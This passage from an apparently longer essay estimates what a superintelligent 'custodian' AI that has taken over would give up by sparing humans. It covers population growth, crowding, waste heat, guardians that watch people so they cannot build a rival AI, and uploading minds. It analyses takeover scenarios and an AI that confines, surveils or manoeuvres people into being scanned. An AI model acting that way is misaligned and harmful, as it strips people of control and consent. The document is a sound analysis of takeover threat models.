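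Some demographers think even these projections are too high. Swanson and Tayman (2025) argue that the world is probably below replacement already. They also point out that the UN expects fertility to fall from 2.25 in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100, and that if it stayed there the population would eventually fall to zero. By the formula above, it would halve about every 160 years. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN does. Red Star News (2026), a Chinese outlet, puts their peak at 9 billion.

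Projections beyond 2100 vary much more. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the demographer Samir KC's central scenario has 4.2 billion people in 2300, but his other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes another study whose median projection for that year is 7.5 billion. At today's rate of energy use per person, even 26 billion people would use energy equal to only about 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

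A later recovery in fertility would stop the population decline but not reverse it. Spears and his colleagues calculate that if the world began returning to replacement fertility in 2125, the population would settle at about 8 billion. If the return began in 2175, it would settle at between 2 and 4 billion.

None of these projections accounts for a custodian AI. Spears and colleagues attribute part of the fall in fertility to better alternatives to having a child. An AI that gave everyone free time and good health would make raising children easier, but it would also improve the alternatives, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

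### Do large families win in the end?

The main argument against lasting decline is natural selection. Suppose one woman has one child and another has three. The women average two children each, but the average family size across their children is 2.5, because three of the four children belong to the larger family. If those children take after their parents, the next generation will want more children than the last.

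Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, add heritable fertility to the UN's projection method. They assume that genes explain 30% of the differences in how many children people have, and that family sizes vary randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution), which means the average child comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation once a country's long fall in birth rates has ended. A country that averaged 1.8 children per woman would be back at 2.1 in about 30 years.

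They project 2.21 children per woman worldwide at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method. That means 12.4 billion people in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and less than a 5% chance that the population stops growing by then. At that fertility, the population would grow by about 0.17% a year in the long run and would need the Sun's whole output in about 18,000 years.

The 30% is uncertain. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review of the genetic research, gives a range from zero to just over 40%, and *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 15%, which would halve the rise per generation. More seriously, the rule leaves out how many children people want. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Research Note* that the rule implies fertility should have been rising in developed countries for the past half century,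 but it fell.

Arenberg and his colleagues also show that a population can shrink even if high-fertility parents tend to have high-fertility children. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters, but only 80% of those daughters go on to have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks by 4% each generation, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

Large families are also getting smaller. In surveys of 48 mostly poorer countries, Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility was falling in all but two. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, fertility was falling in every group. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than women born in the 1940s.

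Galiani and Sosa (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Composition Beats Collapse*. They simulate ten generations in which parents try to pass on their way of life, and find that groups with many children and few leavers grow large enough to make the whole population grow. But the result depends on how they group people. The simulated American population shrinks when they group it by race and grows when they group it by religion. This is partly because they measure the religious groups' fertility among women who have finished having children, some of whose children were born when families were larger.

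The Amish, a Christian farming people in North America who mostly live without modern technology, are the best example of a group that has kept growing. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 Amish, that they have five or more children per family, and that at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) makes the less favourable assumption that about a quarter leave. Even then, the Amish would need only about 2.8 children per woman to keep their numbers from falling.

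If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, as Elizabethtown College says they do, there would be 8.2 billion of them in about 285 years. If each of them also used as much energy as the average person does today, they would need the Sun's whole output in under 1,200 years. Humanity as a whole, growing at 1% a year, would take much longer to reach that point, even though only one person in 20,000 is Amish today. But Amish growth may be slowing. They added 10,245 people in the past year, and at that growth rate they would double in 28 years.

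The evidence favours a stable or shrinking population for the next two or three centuries. The selection argument is stronger over thousands of years, because growth could resume if just one group kept its fertility above replacement and its children stayed in the group. Arenberg and his colleagues show that this needn't happen, but they can't rule it out, and some group might manage it in the hundred generations that 3,000 years allows.

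### Density and private space

People can feel crowded long before they run short of sunlight. Many fears about crowding come from John Calhoun's studies of animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In 1968 he put four pairs of mice in an enclosure about two and a half metres across, with plenty of food and water and no predators. Their numbers rose to about 2,200 in just over a year and a half. By then some mice were attacking others, mothers were neglecting their young, and many males did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Soon no more young survived, and the colony died out.

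Calhoun's mouse experiment is weak evidence about people, who can put up walls, take turns and agree to keep quiet at night. Crowding people also differs from what happened to the mice, because Calhoun had provided enough nesting space for more than 3,800 of them and the colony collapsed well before it ran out of room. Young mice that can't find a place in a group normally leave, but these had nowhere to go. That problem might carry over to a sealed habitat.

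Studies of people have found much milder effects. In the early 1970s the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put groups of students in rooms of different sizes for hours at a time, and they did about as well on tests in the small rooms as in the large ones. But we may not be able to learn much about a lifetime of crowding from a few hours with strangers. In 1972 the sociologists Omer Galle, Walter Gove and Miller McPherson compared 75 areas of Chicago and found that social problems were more closely correlated with the number of people per room than with the number of buildings on the land. Poor people often live in crowded homes, which makes it hard to separate the effects of crowding from those of poverty.

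Whether people feel crowded also depends on how they share space. Andrew Baum and Stuart Valins compared students on long dormitory corridors, where about 34 people shared a bathroom and lounge, with students in suites for four to six. Both groups had about the same floor space per person. The students on the corridors felt more crowded and were more likely to avoid other people, probably because they kept running into neighbours they hadn't chosen to meet.

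A crowded city can still be a good place to live. In Hong Kong, median living space is only about 16 square metres per person, but life expectancy is about 85. Many residents would love a spare room, and the AI could provide one without using much land. An extra 12-square-metre room for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, in ten-storey buildings, would cover about 10,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Cyprus.

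Crowding might also slow population growth. *How many parents does it take?* (2026) describes a model in which young adults have fewer children as land becomes scarce. In the model, the population keeps growing if they respond too little, collapses if they respond too strongly, and stabilizes only in between. Hong Kong fits this idea, with fewer than one child per woman on average, though high rents and long working hours may explain much of the low birth rate.

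### How many people would fit

If the AI left half of the Earth's land wild and gave each person 2,000 square metres of the rest, as in the Ceres habitats, there would be room for about 37 billion people. To save land, they could grow their food indoors under the 1977 lamps, which would bring their power use to about 8,200 watts each. Their waste heat would warm the Earth by less than 0.2 °C.

If people have less room, heat becomes the limit on their number. About 150 billion people, each with 500 square metres and using 8,200 watts, would warm the planet by 0.7 °C. At the density of the 1975 torus, 1.1 trillion people would fit on the same half of the land, but they would warm the planet by about 5 °C, close to the level that could cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

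Habitats could hold far more. At 10,000 tonnes per person, the asteroid belt has enough mass for 240 trillion people to live among trees.

| Where people live | Number of people | Years to fill at 1% growth | Years to fill at 0.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Earth's land, 2,000 m² each | 37 billion | 150 | 1,500 |
| Half of Earth's land, 500 m² each | 150 billion | 290 | 2,900 |
| Half of Earth's land, 67 m² each | 1.1 trillion | 490 | 4,900 |
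| Habitats made from the asteroid belt, 2,000 m² each | 240 trillion | 1,030 | 10,300 |

If only a hundredth of the belt were usable, the habitats would fill up about 460 years sooner at 1% growth.

### Which growth rates stay negligible

While the AI's industry is doubling every year, even a fast-growing human population takes a smaller share of its power each year. The share starts to rise only when the AI runs out of room to expand. If the AI ends up with the Sun's whole output, and a billionth of that counts as negligible, people can use up to 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 21,000 times what they use now. The fastest steady growth that stays within this limit depends on how far ahead the AI looks:

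| Horizon | Fastest growth per year | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 2.16 |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 2.1006 |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 2.1000006 |

Most families could have three children for a thousand years, and the AI would still give up almost nothing. Over a million years, this would remain true only if the population hardly grew. If fertility stays below replacement, the AI gives up less over time.

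An impatient AI would worry less about this growth. If it discounts the future at 2% a year, looking after a population of constant size forever is as bad for it as bearing 50 years of today's cost at once. With 1% growth, that only doubles, to 100 years' worth. But if its discount rate is no higher than the growth rate, the total rises without limit as long as the growth continues. A patient AI would hardly mind waiting a year to keep the Earth intact, but it therefore has more reason to worry about population growth.

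The AI could also give people one star and nothing more, which would cap what it gives up at a negligible share of the reachable universe's starlight. At 1% annual growth, people would be using all of the star's light after about 3,100 years, and each additional person would then leave less for everyone else.

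## Attention, computing power and scanned minds

A custodian AI has to use some of its computing power to look after people, whether it gives them a star or only a town. It has to keep their air clean, plan its own construction around them and perhaps stop them from creating a rival AI. The estimates of energy, land and delay do not include this computing power, which the AI could use for something else.

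### Planning around people

A LessWrong writer argued in 2024 that an AI wouldn't bother with people, mainly because they would complicate its plans, just as extra terms make a polynomial equation harder to solve. Similarly, a pendulum's swing is easy to predict, but the motion becomes very hard to predict once a second pendulum hangs from the first. Engineers often simplify a problem by setting a small quantity to zero or assuming that both halves of a structure behave alike, and fewer of these shortcuts would work if people might be living in one half. The AI's hardware and software would have to allow for people too, so it would lose shortcuts at every level. The writer even thought that working out how much sunlight to spare would probably take more effort than the sunlight was worth to the AI.

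The arithmetic makes this last claim hard to believe. With the Sun's whole output, a Dyson swarm could perhaps do 10⁴² operations a second. That allows 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, roughly a thousandth of what good AI chips use today. The sunlight that strikes the Earth would then power

4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁴² ≈ 4.5 × 10³² operations a second

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* estimates, from the number of connections in the brain and how often they fire, that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the higher figure, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 80 years. The AI could therefore do as much thinking about the Earth's sunlight as 1.8 million people could in their whole lives, using only one second's worth of that sunlight.

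The writer's other, more serious worry is that the AI would have to keep allowing for people forever. How much attention this takes depends on whether the AI can confine people to one part of its plans. A company laying a pipeline can mark a newt pond on the map and go round it, without thinking about newts at every weld. An AI could mark off the Earth in the same way, and then it wouldn't need to consider people when planning for other galaxies.

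Even if this worked badly, a patient AI would lose little. Suppose its industry would otherwise double every year, and allowing for people makes it grow 1% more slowly all the way from humanity's 2019 power supply to the Sun's full output, which is about 44 doublings. The AI would finish about five months late and, at Ord's rate, lose 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies. Growing 10% more slowly would delay it by almost five years and lose it slightly less than a billionth of them. In a race, though, a rival that ignored people and grew at full speed would be about 20 times as large as this slower AI when the rival reached the Sun's full output.

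### Priorities too small to bother with

An AI might want people to live well but never act on it. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt observes that human organisations basically never do a good job on tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their other work. One reason is transaction costs, the time and trouble it takes to arrange anything. If a company with $10 billion a year spent a billionth of it on bees, it would have $10 to spend. A manager who earns $100 an hour would use that up in six minutes, leaving no money for the bees.

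Greenblatt thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and roughly a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough because of neglect, impatience or a race between AIs. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

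A superintelligence could also divide its attention more finely than a company can. It could set up a small program that worked only on human affairs and give it a fixed amount of computing power. With a billionth of a Dyson swarm's computing power, the program could do as much thinking as a million human brains for every person alive.

Flourishing is easier to neglect than subsistence, because it is harder to check whether people like their children's school than whether they are alive. But people can look after most of their own flourishing. If the AI supplies a town with power and otherwise leaves it alone, the residents will mend the playground and work out the school timetable without help.

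### Ten guardians each

Soares thinks taking people apart would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building another superintelligence, since they would try to evade the monitors. Shulman replied under *But why would the AI kill us?* that several police officers per human would take little compared with that person's metabolism, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The same officers could run the habitat and its machinery.

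Shulman gave no figures, but a rough sum supports him. If each of 8 billion people has ten guardians, and each guardian does 10¹⁵ operations a second, they need

8 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁴² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶ of the swarm's computing power

That is about 4 watts per person, compared with 100 watts for the person's body. But 10¹⁵ operations a second is less than the estimate for one human brain, so it may be too little for a superintelligence.

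| Operations per second for each guardian | Power for one person's ten guardians | Share of the swarm for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 4 W | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁷, the higher estimate for a human brain | 380 W | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰, a thousand times as much | 380,000 W | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

Shulman's comparison with metabolism holds only in the top row. With the most powerful guardians, the share rises above a trillionth of one star's light, but it would still be less than 10⁻³¹ of the reachable universe's starlight.

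Thinking can take very little energy. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that the human brain runs on 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity. Ten guardians as efficient as brains would use 200 watts.

The early years are different, because on today's chips, giving people ten guardians each, even of the kind in the top row, would take about 4 kilowatts per person. For everyone, that comes to nearly twice the rate at which humanity used energy in 2019. This gives a new custodian AI another reason to keep people locked up.

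Free people may not need more attention than confined ones. A prison needs far more guards per person than a town needs police, partly because prisoners want to get out. The air in a sealed shelter also needs constant monitoring, while people in an ordinary town can cook, shop and look after each other. But people who can travel and use laboratories could do more damage. If freedom took 100 small guardians per person instead of ten, the extra 90 would use about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the swarm. That is trivial for an AI with a swarm, but before it has one, guarding people might take more resources than any other part of letting them out. Some people might also not feel very free with 100 guardians watching them.

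### Are scanned minds cheaper than bodies?

An AI could avoid some of this work by running people as scanned minds, who can't cut a power line or physically leave the computer they run on. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think digital minds would probably also be cheaper to support. They expect the hardware for a mind to become much cheaper than a human brain and body. Digital minds also wouldn't need physical housing or transport, or suffer from pollution, disease or old age.

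*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for hardly arguing for this and citing no evidence. As a rough check, a scanned mind running at the brain estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second would use 38 watts on the swarm's hardware, compared with 290 for a living person at subsistence. On today's chips it would use about 38,000 watts. Scanned minds would use less power than living people only once chips were about 130 times as efficient as today's, or 13 times if the lower brain estimate is right. They might need more computing power if the details inside each connection matter, or less if much of the brain's activity only makes up for unreliable cells.

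People also have to be scanned first, which for now costs far more than feeding them. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), mapping a brain's connections cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and the cost is heading towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost around $100 billion, and mapping eight billion would cost about seven million times the world's yearly output. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists think they are probably a few decades from emulating a human brain, though a superintelligence would presumably get there sooner.

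Running a scanned mind requires both a record of how that particular brain is wired and knowledge of the rules by which neurons compute and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning the brain and learning these rules as separate tasks. An AI short of time could scan people first and work out the rules later. But today's detailed scanning methods cut the brain into thin slices, so the AI couldn't rescan it if the first scan missed something important.

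### Why the difference may not matter

Greenblatt thinks that once AIs have secured their power, keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources needed to upload them. One reader found even a thousand times implausibly low, because the AI would have to support living people generation after generation, whereas it could store scans without running them.

Greenblatt replied that a patient AI would lose far more from the initial delay, which he expects to be about the same whether the AI scans people or shelters them. His reply largely persuaded the reader.

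The figures support him. A month's delay would put 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies beyond the AI's reach. Running scans of eight billion people instead of supporting their bodies at subsistence would save it only about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ of the reachable universe's starlight, a fraction about 3 × 10²³ times smaller. Scans would save a patient AI a noticeable amount only if scanning people were quicker than sheltering them. If people could stay at home while the AI grew its industry in space, scanning would be slower.

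Storing scans without running them also saves the power needed to run minds, but that power is only 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. One commenter thought an AI would leave scans paused until it met another AI that valued biological minds. The commenter considered such a meeting so unlikely that this was effectively death. Greenblatt agrees that a scan nobody ever runs counts as a death, but he expects the AI to run at least some scans because this takes so little power that almost any motive would be enough. His argument doesn't cover an AI with no motive to run them.

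### A good life for a scanned mind

A scanned mind that is already running would need almost no extra power to move from subsistence to flourishing, for example from a blank room to a village by the sea. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* estimates that human senses can take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second, and concludes that simulating everything a person senses takes negligible computing power compared with simulating the brain. If each bit took a thousand operations, a person's surroundings would need 10¹¹ operations a second. That is a millionth of what the mind needs at the higher estimate, or about 0.00004 watts.

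| Way of keeping a person | Subsistence | A modest good life | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living body, with crops grown outdoors | 290 W | 485 W | 195 W |
| Running scan, on the swarm's hardware | 38 W | 38.00004 W | 0.00004 W |
| Stored scan | Almost nothing | Impossible until someone runs it | 38 W to run it |

Giving scanned people company takes little extra computing power because the other people are already being simulated. Simulated woods also take little if they only have to look and smell right. Animals with minds would take more, but a fruit fly has only about 140,000 neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion. If the power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, about 600,000 simulated flies would need as much as one person.

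Children are the exception, since every new mind needs another 38 watts. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can copy itself as fast as someone can supply the hardware, so population growth that takes humans centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. The Sun could power about 10²⁵ such minds. If eight billion scanned people and all their copies each made one copy a year, they would reach that number in about 50 years. An AI could let scanned people raise children at an ordinary pace, but it would have to limit copying.

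The AI could also save power by running the scanned minds more slowly. A mind run at a tenth of normal speed would use about a tenth of the power, and the person wouldn't notice unless they looked at a clock in the outside world.

These savings don't make a good life likely. Cold Takes' *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* warns that whoever runs a digital person's virtual surroundings could have almost unlimited control over that person. Someone in a physical town might at least hide a letter or climb a fence, but a scanned person could do so only if the AI's simulation allowed it. The AI could also turn the village back into a blank room at any moment.

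### An offer people might have to accept

An AI that wanted people to flourish could have a strong reason to scan them. The power needed for one modest physical life would run about 13 scanned minds, each in pleasant surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. They say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds if energy were scarce.

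Energy needn't be scarce if the AI can use a whole star. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest, tentatively, that in a world with very many digital minds, humans might do 90% as well with 0.01% of all resources as they would with everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* finds it unclear how they arrived at these figures, though presumably extra resources help less once people are rich. In any case, 0.01% of the Sun's output is nearly 5 trillion watts for each of eight billion people. The AI could keep everyone in their own body and still use the other 99.99% for digital minds.

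One of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that manoeuvred people into choosing between death, a physical life at a fixed standard of living, and a scanned life perhaps a thousand times richer. The reader thought most people would choose the scan on reflection, but doubted that this would be real consent. It isn't obvious that most people would prefer a barely satisfying shelter to a comfortable simulation.

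The AI would decide how poor the physical option was. Raising everyone from physical subsistence to a modest good life would take about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, so an AI with a Dyson swarm couldn't reasonably claim that it lacked the energy. An AI that had just taken over might have a better excuse, because the same improvement would take energy equal to about 9% of what humanity used in 2019.

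### Does a scanned person survive?

Scanning saves nobody if the scan is only a copy. A running scan would have the person's memories and character, love the same people and insist that it was the original person. Many people think that is enough for the person to have survived. But suppose a scanner leaves a man unharmed, and the technician tells him that she can now shoot him because his scan is safe. He would probably object, and the scan wouldn't comfort him much.

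Greenblatt's test is whether the person would object on reflection. One reader questioned this, thinking that fully informed people might not object but that most people, with their current beliefs, would see uploading as closer to death than to survival. Another commenter thought many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo. Soares asked what "death" would mean if an AI sold several copies of you, or if aliens distorted your mind before running it billions of years later.

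Greenblatt admits the question is messy but doesn't think it changes his estimates much. He finds it fairly natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who regard it as death, unless there is no better option, because keeping them physically alive takes so few extra resources.

An AI that wasn't sure who was right could let each person decide whether to be scanned. Even if everyone refused, giving them all a modest physical life instead of a simulated one would take only about 450 more watts per person, which adds up to about 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.
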